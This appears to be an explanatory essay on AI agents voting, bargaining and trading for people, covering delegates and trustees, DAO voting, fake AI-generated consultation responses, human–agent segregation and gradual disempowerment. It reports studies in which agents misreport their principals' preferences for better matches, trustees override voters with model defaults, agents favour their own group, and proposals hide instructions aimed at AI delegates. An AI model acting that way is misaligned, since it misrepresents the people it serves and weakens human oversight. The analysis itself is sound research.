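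The counting rule made more difference. The usual method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The method of equal shares, which Aarau used, gives each voter an equal part of the budget that can go only to projects the voter supports. Under this rule and a similar one, the winners chosen by AI votes matched the real winners about 70% on average, even though the individual votes matched poorly. Cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so many of them win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the voters, 84% of the winning projects still won. This protects a town from inaccurate delegates, but it also means that similar winners are weak evidence that any voter's delegate voted correctly.

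### An agent that votes on its own judgement

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared agents that predict a person's vote with trustees that decide what is good for the person. They wrote profiles of 100 invented Americans and had four models vote for them. In one version of the trustee, the model estimated the short-term and long-term benefits of each vote for the person and combined them:

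benefit = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

The trustee casts whichever vote scores higher. Suppose it scores a petrol tax at 30 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and no tax at 60 and 50. With equal weights, the tax loses 50 to 55. If α, the weight on the short term, is 0.2, the tax wins 62 to 52. Whoever sets α can therefore change the vote without learning anything new about the voter.

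AI trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave with no voter profile. On contested issues such as immigration and pensions, GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time when it predicted people's votes and 83% when it acted as a trustee. If 30 agents voted alongside 70 evenly divided people, the default side's chance of winning would be about 75% with agents that predicted people's votes and 98% with trustees.

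The drift varied widely between groups. Averaged across the models, agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles, barely changed for independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It also rose much more for low-income profiles than for high-income ones. Republican voters would lose the most by letting such a trustee vote for them, at least on questions where experts disagree.

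On five issues where experts largely agree, including vaccination and climate change, most trustees moved closer to the experts. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of trustees. But every model's default already matched the expert view on all five, so the test can't show whether the trustees were following the evidence or falling back on their defaults again. The voters were invented, so nobody could ask them whether they approved.

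### Agreeing with the winner

Researchers can test agents on the large record of votes from blockchain organisations. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), holders of its digital tokens vote on matters such as software changes and spending. Each token usually carries one vote, as Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) explain in *Slaying the Dragon*.

Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (*DAO-AI*, 2025) had an agent based on GPT-4o mini choose how to vote on 3,383 past proposals in eight DAOs. The agent could read each proposal, forum discussions, earlier decisions and the votes so far. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average person who had voted at least five times. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

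That conclusion goes too far because most of the votes were close to unanimous, with the winning option getting 99% of the tokens on the median proposal. On the 156 proposals where the winner got no more than 60%, the agent picked it only 54% of the time. The agent's lead over people also nearly disappeared on a measure that counts tokens instead of voters, where it scored 91.2% and people scored 90.8%. The agent didn't simply copy the running tally, since it did almost as well without it. But it was instructed to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, so it acted as a trustee for the DAO and didn't represent any particular token holder.

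Agreement with the majority would be a poor measure of representation even in close votes. If a principal is on the losing side in four votes out of ten, a delegate that always picks the winner agrees with the result every time but with its principal only 60% of the time. It fails exactly when the principal dissents. If everybody had such a delegate, every vote would look unanimous, and nobody could tell a popular decision from a divisive one.

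Low and colleagues describe a standard, proposed by Jarrett and colleagues, under which a representative should lead the group to the same outcome as the person they represent would have. This standard helps check whether AI delegates distort a decision, but in a lopsided vote any delegate meets it, however badly it represents the person.

### Reasons to mislead one's own delegate

A delegate that distorts what people tell it gives them a reason to lie to it. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, worked out how much a principal can gain this way. The delegate turns each report into an action, so a lie can only produce an action that some report would trigger. It follows that

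largest gain from lying = value of the best action any report can trigger − value of the action an honest report triggers

Dube calls this difference the delegate's within-range regret. Honest reporting is optimal exactly when this regret is zero, meaning that an honest report already gets the best action the delegate can be led to take.

The theorem comes from the study of auctions. Suppose a painting is worth $200 to a buyer, the highest bidder pays their own bid, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $300. The buyer's best bid is $100. A delegate that always bids 40% of the value the buyer reports would bid $80 if the buyer reported honestly, but $100 if the buyer claimed a value of $250. The lie raises the buyer's expected gain from $32 to $33.33.

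The same reasoning applies to a vote. Suppose a committee adopts the median of its members' proposed budgets. A member who wants $8,000 has no reason to exaggerate when voting in person, because a false figure can't move the median closer to $8,000. But if a delegate moves every figure halfway towards its model's default of $12,000, it will vote for $10,000 if the member is honest, and for $8,000 only if the member claims to want $4,000.

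Dube proves that if a restriction on a delegate keeps an honest report from getting the best result but leaves that result available through another report, honesty isn't optimal. A filter that alters the delegate's choice afterwards often rewards people for rewording their requests. If the delegate chooses the best option within known limits, honesty remains optimal, but people may have to give up the result they wanted most. In a simulated auction with 25 commercial models, Dube reduced high bids after the models made them, and an inflated report did better than an honest one with every model.

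People may not know which lie would get them the result they want, however. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a user who overstates a taste for humour because an AI assistant avoids jokes in professional emails. The exaggeration works if the assistant can write only a funny email or a serious one. If it can also mix the two, exaggerating may produce a worse email than honesty would.

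People can also mislead a delegate by saying too little. In *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) model two people whose delegates fill gaps in what they are told with the language model's default preference. Explaining a preference takes effort, so neither person explains it fully. Suppose the default is 50 on a 100-point scale, Alice wants 80 and Bob wants 70. If Alice explains enough to move her delegate 60% of the way from the default to her preference, and Bob only 30%, the delegates argue for 68 and 56. They settle on the midpoint, 62, whereas Alice and Bob would have settled on 75 in person.

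People who want similar things are tempted to leave it to each other to explain what they want to their delegates. Opponents explain more, because each has to counter the other's delegate. Their delegates' errors can also cancel. If Alice wants 80, Bob wants 20, and each delegate starts at 50 and moves 60% of the way toward what its person wants, the delegates argue for 68 and 32. The average is 50, the same as if Alice and Bob had argued for themselves.

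An AI delegate may also misreport its principal's preferences to get a better result. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents in the Boston mechanism, which considers first choices first, so a participant can sometimes get a better match by ranking a safe option at the top. Agents that knew everyone's preferences and the number of places misreported their own preferences and got better matches, partly at the expense of others. Under another rule that was harder to manipulate, misreporting often backfired. Voting rules that rely on people being too busy or too honest to manipulate them could therefore work less well when agents vote for them.

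### More voters, less discussion

The best argument for AI delegates is that few people vote in some places. Capponi and colleagues report that turnout in DAOs is often well below 10% of eligible members. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) looked at 36 DAOs that require tokens to be registered before voting, and found that in 32 of them fewer than half of the eligible tokens were registered. They also cite an earlier finding that in most DAOs, three wallets held more than half of the voting power used.

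If three wallets vote with 6% of all tokens and other owners vote with only 4%, the three wallets control 60% of the vote. If AI delegates voted with the remaining 90% of tokens as their owners wished, the three wallets' share would fall to 6%. But if those delegates all ran on one company's model and shared its defaults, those defaults would control the vote instead. Pahari and colleagues found that delegation to human proxies, which DAOs introduced to raise participation, had already helped to concentrate power.

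Delegates also save time. In the model with Alice and Bob, Chen and colleagues find that delegates leave the pair better off overall only if the burden of taking part in person outweighs the distortion. This favours using delegates for the dozens of minor technical votes a DAO may hold and having people vote themselves on the few that matter most to them.

The main loss is deliberation. People who discuss a decision may learn that it would harm a neighbour, or that they were wrong about the cost, and may change their minds. When agents discuss it for them, they aren't there to learn these things. Low and colleagues note that users may still learn from reading the agents' final statement, but they have no evidence yet that this happens.

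Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustees could give model providers considerable power over decisions. Anyone who writes a proposal could also exploit the delegates by hiding instructions in it. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI systems that draft group statements and found that the attacks' success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric.

The evidence so far supports using AI delegates for simple, frequent decisions when people otherwise wouldn't vote. It doesn't support using them for complex ballots, or letting them vote on their own judgement where values differ.

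### Comments that nobody wrote

Officials and politicians often treat the number of responses to a public consultation as a sign of what people want, even though a consultation isn't a vote. AI makes those numbers much easier to fake. In October 2023 the British government asked the public about restrictions on vaping and received 118,756 responses. According to a study by researchers at Edinburgh and Bath universities, reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*, machines generated 90,835 of them, and all but two of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

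Officials removed the fake responses before they assessed opinion. Of the genuine responses, 79.6% supported restrictions, but support would have appeared to be about 19% if the fakes had stayed in. The fakes were fairly easy to spot because they came from a small group of internet addresses and repeated the same wording. A current AI model could write 90,000 different letters. The researchers couldn't establish who was behind the campaign.

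In 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules meant to phase out gas appliances. The comments came through CiviClick, an AI-powered campaigning platform, according to public records described in a news report republished by Government Technology. The regulator's board then rejected the rules by seven votes to five, Canary Media reports. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes complaints about similar campaigns in North Carolina and the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents said they hadn't sent messages that carried their names.

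The Los Angeles case is less clear than the British one. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, most of those who replied denied writing the comments. CleanTechnica (2026) reports "at least three" denials, so the number may have been very small. Nobody knows how many of the 20,000 comments were sent without consent, or whether they changed any board member's vote.

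With AI's help, someone who struggles with official English may finally be able to object to a planning decision, and the letter still expresses their own opinion. But AI-written letters also take up officials' time. A caseworker for a British MP estimates that AI helped to write about half of the emails her office receives, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. A representative of local government lawyers reckons that most complaints to councils are now ten times as long as before.

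Officials have begun using AI to read public responses that AI helped to write. In Britain, a government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* Faster reading helps with the volume, but it can't show whether a real person is behind each response. Another MP's office has stopped answering one-click campaigns that send ready-made letters, so real constituents who use them no longer get a reply.

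## When humans and agents deal mainly with their own kind

A shop that blocks shopping agents and an MP's office that ignores ready-made emails both reduce contact between people and machines. If enough contact disappears, the result is segregation, where humans deal mainly with humans and agents mainly with agents. Segregation can develop without anybody planning it, and it can harm or protect people, depending on what still passes between the two sides.

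### Measuring segregation

A simple index compares the share of deals that cross between humans and agents with the share that chance would produce:

segregation = 1 − (observed share of crossing deals / share expected if partners met at random)

If half the participants in a market are agents and partners are matched at random, about half of all deals should be between a person and an agent. If only 10% are, the index is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8. The index is 0 when people and agents mix as they would by chance, 1 when they never deal with each other, and negative when they deal with each other more than chance would predict, as in a shop where agents do all the selling and people do all the buying.

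The expected share of deals between humans and agents depends on how common agents are. If agents make up a share p of a large market, the probability that a random deal is between a human and an agent is 2p(1 − p). When agents make up 10% of the market, the expected share is 18%, so a market where 10% of deals are between humans and agents would score only 0.44.

The index also depends on whether p is a share of participants or of activity. If half the participants are agents, but each agent takes part in nine times as many deals as each person, agents fill 90% of the places in deals. Chance would then again produce 18% crossing deals, and measuring p by activity lowers the index from 0.8 to 0.44. Two thirds of the deals that involve a person are with an agent, so an index of 0.8 would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether people can still reach agents.

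Calculating the index requires knowing which participants are agents. Without that information, researchers can look for a split from the pattern of dealings alone, using the Fiedler vector, a network measure covered in the next part.

### How mild preferences separate two groups

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) listed several sources of segregation. The practices of organisations can separate people, and so can specialised communication systems. Groups can also separate because they differ in something else, such as income. Schelling's best-known model, set out in the same paper, is about a further source, the combined effect of individual choices.

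In the model, two kinds of people live on the squares of a board. Anyone with too few neighbours of their own kind moves to an empty square. Even if everyone wants only a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, the board usually ends up strongly segregated, although a mixed arrangement could satisfy them all. Each move leaves the old neighbourhood with one fewer resident of that kind, which can make others of the same kind leave too.

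Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, moved Schelling's model from a board to online communities. He spread 100 participants, each holding one of two opposing opinions, over 20 communities. At each step, one participant met ten others from the same community and left for another community if too few of them agreed. Separation was nearly complete once participants wanted just 12% of their contacts to share their opinion, a much weaker preference than separation requires in Schelling's model.

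Separation starts by chance. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that at most one of ten contacts shares a participant's opinion is about 1 in 93. A participant who wants at least 12% of contacts to share their opinion will then leave, which makes the same outcome more likely for the remaining participants who hold that opinion.

The same arithmetic applies to a forum of people and agents. Suppose a person checks ten replies and leaves if no more than one comes from another person. The chance of leaving at each check is 1% if half the members are agents, 15% if 70% are, and 38% if 80% are. These departures would raise the agents' share even if the agents had no preference about whom they talk to.

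Törnberg's simulation gave each participant about 1,000 chances to move, but real people have friends, habits and other reasons to stay. He doesn't expect the same spiral on networks such as X, where unfollowing someone changes a user's own feed but hardly affects anyone else's. He also suggests that algorithms that show people more of their own kind could keep a mixed community together, because fewer members would feel outnumbered.

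Strong segregation is therefore only weak evidence that the preferences behind it are strong. Schelling (1969) had already raised this problem in *Models of Segregation*. A score of 0.8 wouldn't show that people dislike agents or that agents avoid people. Experiments that measure those preferences directly give better evidence.

### Agents that choose AI-written offers

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer items when other models describe them. They collected 109 product adverts, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people, and had five models write their own versions. Each model then saw a human text and an AI text about the same item and recommended one, as a shopping or research assistant would. Thirteen human research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what.

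| Item | GPT-4's text: chosen by models | GPT-4's text: chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If the AI texts were better, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. For products, people preferred the human advert, so quality is unlikely to explain the gap between models and people there. The gap is much smaller for papers and films, and disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Thirteen people are also weak evidence of what humans prefer, and all the models are now old.

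Many models also tended to pick whichever text came first. Laurito and colleagues showed the models every pair in both orders, but this habit can still make a preference look weaker than it is. A model that automatically picks the first text 80% of the time, and prefers the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, chooses AI texts only 58% of the time overall.

The models seem to share a taste for model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the same data to see whether each model favoured its own writing. For products, models preferred their own text to the human one 78.8% of the time, and preferred other models' texts to the human one 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The data would probably have revealed a five-point difference, but not a three-point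 one.

A seller wouldn't need to use the same model as the buyer, then, because one AI-written advert would appeal to all the buyers' models. The bias also separates people who use AI to write from people who don't, more than it separates humans from agents. A potter who has a chatbot rewrite her listing gets most of the advantage. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of using AI this way a "gate tax", and it falls hardest on people who can't afford a good model or don't want to use one.

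Labels can shift preferences towards human writing. According to Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025), Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals asked 556 people and a panel of models which of two texts better captured a given style. They sometimes swapped the human and AI labels, and both people and models leaned towards whichever text was labelled human. The result suggests that disclosure rules could weaken or even reverse models' preference for AI-written offers, although judging style is different from choosing a product.

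### Do agents treat people as outsiders?

Agents might also favour other agents because of who those agents are, regardless of how they write. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two groups and had each choose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one version, the middle option gave both recipients 12 points, and each step away from it moved a point from one to the other. When one recipient was from the agent's own group and the other wasn't, agents gave an average of about 15 points to the insider and 9 to the outsider. When both recipients belonged to the same group, agents split the points almost evenly.

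The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. This happened in all three versions of the task, including one where the outsider lost only about half as much when an insider gained. So without interference, the agents favoured some agents over others but did not favour agents over people.

Wang and colleagues argue that this restraint is fragile because it depends on the agent believing that it is dealing with people. They revived the bias by altering the agents' profiles or memories so that the agents falsely believed they were not dealing with people. In an ordinary online market, an agent may not know whether the other side is human. But the experiments deliberately planted a false belief, so they are weaker evidence about agents that are merely unsure.

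These agents also gave up nothing by favouring their own group, since they were dividing other participants' points. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 18 models both when favouritism meant giving up their own points and when it didn't, using groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. When GPT-4.1 mini had to give away all ten points, it gave the member of its own group an average of 6.2 more than the outsider. When it could keep points for itself, the difference was 1.8.

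Experience had a stronger effect. After ten rounds in which agents could see who gave what to whom, favouritism increased by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, even though agents could keep points. Agents also favoured strangers with the same group name. When Chen replaced the record with an invented one in which both groups treated each other equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When the invented record showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, the agent favoured the other group too.

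Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided the points evenly after ordinary play, but Astra still favoured one group after reading an invented record of strong favouritism. None of Chen's groups contained people. If the finding carries over to mixed markets, early habits there would matter a lot, because agents would learn to favour one another or to treat others fairly depending on which they mostly saw. Most of the models also gave more weight to an individual's own record than to the group, so a person with a good reputation could overcome the bias.

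Agents may have a practical reason to deal with their own kind too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can make agents cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. If an agent expects its partner to reason exactly as it does, it can expect the partner to cooperate whenever it does, which is harder to assume of a human.

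Some models cooperate less with people who use AI. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model had $10 and could send any part of it to another player. The amount tripled on the way, and the other player could return some of it. After ten exchanges in which the other player had repaid its trust, a model that had learned to expect bad behaviour from AI users sent $7.30 to a person, but $3.70 to someone described as using an AI assistant. Models that had learned to expect good behaviour sent about $8.60 to both. So what agents learn about AI users can make them less willing to deal with AI-assisted partners, as well as more willing.

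### People who pay AI less

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* reports the best evidence on the human side, from an experiment in which 2,234 people bargained in groups of three. In each of ten rounds they had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost cash value as time passed. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but people made every decision, and no player knew their own label. Any difference in earnings between the two labels therefore came from how others reacted to them.

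In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 a round on average, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled Human. Players who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering about 3.3 points to the opponent labelled Human and about 2.5 to the one labelled AI. The gap was almost twice as large in groups where two of the three players were labelled Human, and showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

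When players labelled Human faced one opponent labelled Human and one labelled AI, 62.9% of their two-player deals were with the opponent labelled Human, compared with 50% expected by chance. This gives a segregation index of 0.26. Players labelled AI in the same position showed almost no preference, with an index of about −0.06.

These figures miss most of the harm. Exclusion from deals accounted for only about 29% of the gap in earnings. The other 71% came from worse terms in deals that did include the players labelled AI, so a market could mix people and agents perfectly and still pay the agents less.

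If an agent acts on someone's behalf, that person bears the loss. The researchers told some groups that the AI players acted for people who had delegated their decisions, and others that the AI players were independent agents. Players labelled AI earned £0.15 less in the first case and £0.16 less in the second. The experiment found little sign that mentioning a human principal helped, though it narrowly failed to rule out a small benefit.

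It isn't clear why people treated AI this way. They may have expected AI players to accept less, or felt less obliged to be fair to them. Those who made a two-player deal with an "AI" kept 5.4 points on average, compared with 5.3 in deals with a "human", so they gained little or nothing by treating AI differently. All the participants were in the United States. No real agents took part, so the experiment can't show whether an agent's bargaining skill would offset the effect of the "AI" label.

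### Speed, formats and habits of speech

People and agents can also separate when neither side prefers its own kind. Suppose an agent needs a courier and asks five agents and five people for quotes. The agents reply within a second and the people within ten minutes, which is prompt for a person. If the buying agent accepts the first adequate offer, it will always hire another agent. Agents in the restaurant market simulated by Bansal and colleagues also tended to accept the first adequate offer. The buying agent could include people by waiting an hour before comparing quotes.

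*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that bargaining between personal assistants will get faster and faster, as share trading did, because each user's agent can gain by making more offers. New technical standards, such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, let agents exchange messages and use other software directly. An agent that searches only through such connections would not find a small business that takes orders by phone.

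Even in plain English, people and agents don't easily settle into a shared way of speaking. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that each can form conventions with its own kind but not with the other. In one experiment, 142 people played a description game with either a person or GPT-5. Instructing GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep shortening its messages made its pairs with people more accurate, and their messages became about as short as those between people. With these instructions, 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% without them. But people still rated human partners higher on every question in the exit survey.

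### Venues for agents alone

Some venues exclude people by design. On Moltbook, a discussion site launched in early 2026, agents post, comment and vote while the people who created them watch. Meta agreed to buy it that March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Founded (2026) reports that security flaws let people pose as agents and publish fake posts, so it is uncertain how much of the activity came from agents. Retailers and airlines that ban agents have the reverse problem, because some agents pass for people.

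An agent-only venue can separate people from agents even when every other venue is well mixed. Suppose people and agents are equally active in a marketplace and pair at random. Of 100 deals, 50 are between a person and an agent, and the index is 0. Agents then start a second marketplace and make 300 deals there among themselves. Across both venues, only 12.5% of deals are now between a person and an agent, compared with about 22% expected by chance, and the index is 0.43. Trading in the first marketplace looks the same as before, so a platform that measures only its own traffic can miss this segregation.

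### What people lose and what they keep

A separate market can take away people's influence over prices they still have to pay. Suppose a hotel sets its room rate at the average of 100 bids, half from people and half from agents. If every person bids $10 more, the rate rises by $5. But if agents settle the rate among themselves and people book afterwards, the rate stays the same even if every person is willing to pay $10 more. People can still refuse to book, which may affect later rates, but this influence is slower and less precise. They also see only the final price, not the rejected offers that would show whether rooms are scarce.

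Mixing can also help agents and their principals. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, people shortened the average trip by taking the road the agents avoided. Agents with their own road network would lose that correction.

Agents might also help to enforce fair treatment, but only among people who deal with them. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model in which one player proposes how to split a sum and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A proposer who offers 10% keeps 90%, while one who offers half keeps 50%, so offering 10% earns less on average once more than 44% of recipients refuse it. Agents that always refused such offers pushed the simulated people towards equal splits. About 58 of these agents alongside 100 simulated human recipients were enough, even when people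 almost always copied whoever earned more. No real people took part, and each refusal loses the agent's principal a deal.

However, separation can protect people's own ways of doing things. In the description game that Chen, Liu and colleagues ran, the all-human group's descriptions became much more alike than those of the group in which a third of the players were agents. Residents might therefore find it easier to reach an agreement in their own words in a forum that excludes agents, but they would lose whatever the agents could have contributed.

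### Permeability

Whether a separate economy of agents shields people from its failures depends on its permeability, meaning how freely money, goods and information pass between it and the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* introduced the term to describe sandbox economies, its name for sets of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. The more permeable the boundary, the more events in one economy affect the other.

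Permeability differs from segregation, which is about who deals with whom. During the flash crash of 2010, high-speed trading firms' programs sold futures mostly to one another, so a segregation index for those trades would have been high. But the prices they moved also applied to everybody's shares, so people felt the effects of trading in which they had almost no part. High segregation with high permeability is probably the worst case for people, because they have little influence over the agents' market but bear its losses.

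A less permeable boundary could contain such a crash. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving agents their own currency, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold the equivalent of $100 million and the exchange converts at most $1 million a day. A panic among the agents could then push only 1% of their money into other markets on the first day, which would give people time to respond. The owners of the agents' balances could still lose everything, and a household that urgently needed its share would have to wait.

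A completely sealed agent economy would be useless to people, since nothing agents earned, made or discovered in it could reach them. A partial barrier still keeps out some benefits along with the failures, and it protects people less as agents do more of the economy's work. If most food distribution ran through agents' markets, a separate currency wouldn't keep shops stocked when those markets failed.

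Agent economies can be planned, such as a test market for new agents, or can emerge as more people and companies adopt agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that the second path will lead to a large, highly permeable economy unless people deliberately change course. No single company or government controls how permeable the whole economy is. An exchange that limited conversions could lose customers to one that didn't, so each exchange has a reason to avoid strict limits, even if all of them would be safer with tighter ones.

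## How a loss of influence in one domain could spread to others

Limits on currency exchange could slow the flow of money out of an agents' market, but influence can spread in other ways. A company that grows rich by selling AI can pay for lobbyists, and a government can use AI to shape what its citizens read. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that links like these could turn many small losses of human influence into a general and permanent one.

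### The argument step by step

1. The economy, the state and culture now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because firms and governments need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
3. AI can replace more and more of this human work and thinking. Competition rewards whoever makes the replacement, and both kinds of influence weaken.
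4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may even struggle to get what they need to survive.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the argument and points out that it doesn't require AI systems to misunderstand their instructions, revolt or plot together. He adds a seventh step, in which owners stop supervising their AI systems because supervision is slow, and owners who insist on it lose to those who don't.

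People could keep a formal right but lose the influence it gave them. Train drivers, for example, can win better pay because a strike stops the trains. If the trains drive themselves, the remaining staff keep the legal right to strike, but the trains run anyway. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, applies the same reasoning to countries in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He argues that liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

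Pensioners complicate this view. Most do no paid work, yet governments compete for their votes and spend heavily on them. Needing people's work can't be the only reason states treat them well. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on everybody else's work, and there is no example yet of a country where hardly anyone's work is needed.

Supporters of the thesis also disagree about which kind of dependence matters. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter that much and thinks what people can do when a government ignores them, such as refusing to work or rebelling, matters more. If he is right, a tax system that still relied on ordinary citizens would offer little protection.

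### Economy, culture and state

Suppose an economy of 100 people produces $100 a day. Wages make up $60, which everyone shares equally. The other $40 is income from property, and ten wealthy people receive $30 of it. The remaining 90 people get $64 in total. Suppose AI then does all the work, output triples to $300, and all of it goes to property owners in the same proportions as before. The 90 people now get $75. They are better off, but their share of income has fallen from 64% to 25%, so firms have much more reason to produce what the other ten want.

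Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people lose influence compared with others but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, where they can't meet even their basic needs. The example shows only the relative kind. For the absolute kind, the 90 would also have to lose their property or become unable to afford land, energy or food.

In culture, the worry is that AI will produce most of what people read, watch and talk to. Until now, beliefs that stopped their followers from working or raising children tended to die out, but culture made by AI wouldn't face that limit. Officials may also rely on AI to draft laws, advise ministers and run the police, which could leave a government that works efficiently but gives citizens few ways to take part.

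These domains can affect one another in both directions.

| From | To | How influence could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | State | AI companies pay for lobbying, and governments come to rely on taxing them |
| Economy | Culture | Companies use AI to produce more of what people see |
| State | Economy | Laws decide what AI agents may own and do |
| State | Culture | Governments use AI to watch and persuade citizens |
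| Culture | State | Voters come to think that AI should make the decisions |
| Culture | Economy | People prefer AI companions and services to human ones |

Each of these routes can also protect people. A government can tax AI profits and pay the money out, and customers who value human work can keep paying for it. Anyone defending the thesis must therefore show that the harmful effects outweigh the protective ones, not just that the domains are connected.

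People may start to lose influence before independent agents are involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams do better but their work reflects their members' values less well, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people want, even while people still do part of it.

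### From market share to policy

Suppose one company's AI assistant wins most of the market for shopping and search. The company then strongly influences which products, and perhaps which news, millions of people see. It uses this influence to build support for rules that favour it, and those rules bring it more customers.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. AI agents still make very few purchases, but the Princeton experiment with sponsored books suggests that a widely used assistant could steer its users' choices. The study of conversations in Hebrew found that AI can also change opinions on public policy. Neither shows that a company has used a popular assistant to win political support.

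The effect of AI-made opinion on policy is even less certain. Nobody knows whether the mass comments on Los Angeles's gas appliance rules changed a vote, and British officials removed the fake responses about vaping before they assessed opinion. Companies can also bypass public opinion by spending directly on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund that began with more than $100 million.

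The last part of the chain, where favourable rules bring the company more customers and the cycle repeats with greater force, is conjecture. Its importance depends on a number that can be called g. Suppose a one-point rise in the company's market share sets off changes in information and policy that later raise the share by another g points. Those g points set off a further rise of g², and so on. If g is less than 1, the total rise is

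1 / (1 − g)

points. With g at 0.1, the original point grows to only 1.1. With g at 0.5 it grows to 2, and with g at 0.9 to 10. If g is 1 or more, the rise continues until something else stops it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how such a cycle could work but don't estimate its strength, so their account is compatible with a small, self-limiting effect as well as with a spiral.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture that reinforce one another. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern fell to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. Sahoo's equations assume that losses in one domain worsen the others, so the simulation shows what would follow from that assumption, but it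 provides no evidence that the assumption is true and doesn't forecast when such losses would occur.

### Backlash

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the thesis includes feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leaves out feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening, blame someone and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI, and campaigners against advanced AI held hunger strikes in 2025. In the cycle above, each gain for AI companies could create opposition that lowers g or makes it negative.

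Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger labour protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over its technology companies. A loss of influence in one country might therefore serve as a warning to others. But countries that give up growth or military strength to protect their citizens could fall behind their competitors.

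The historical evidence only partly supports Jedlička. As he acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers succeeded largely because the studios still needed them, and according to the thesis, AI would remove that leverage. The success of present-day strikes is therefore weak evidence of how protest would fare once employers could manage without the protesters.

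### Owners and voters keep their legal powers

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing human work with AI wouldn't take the economy away from humans. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. In either case, people would still have most of the money, and their demand would still shape culture.

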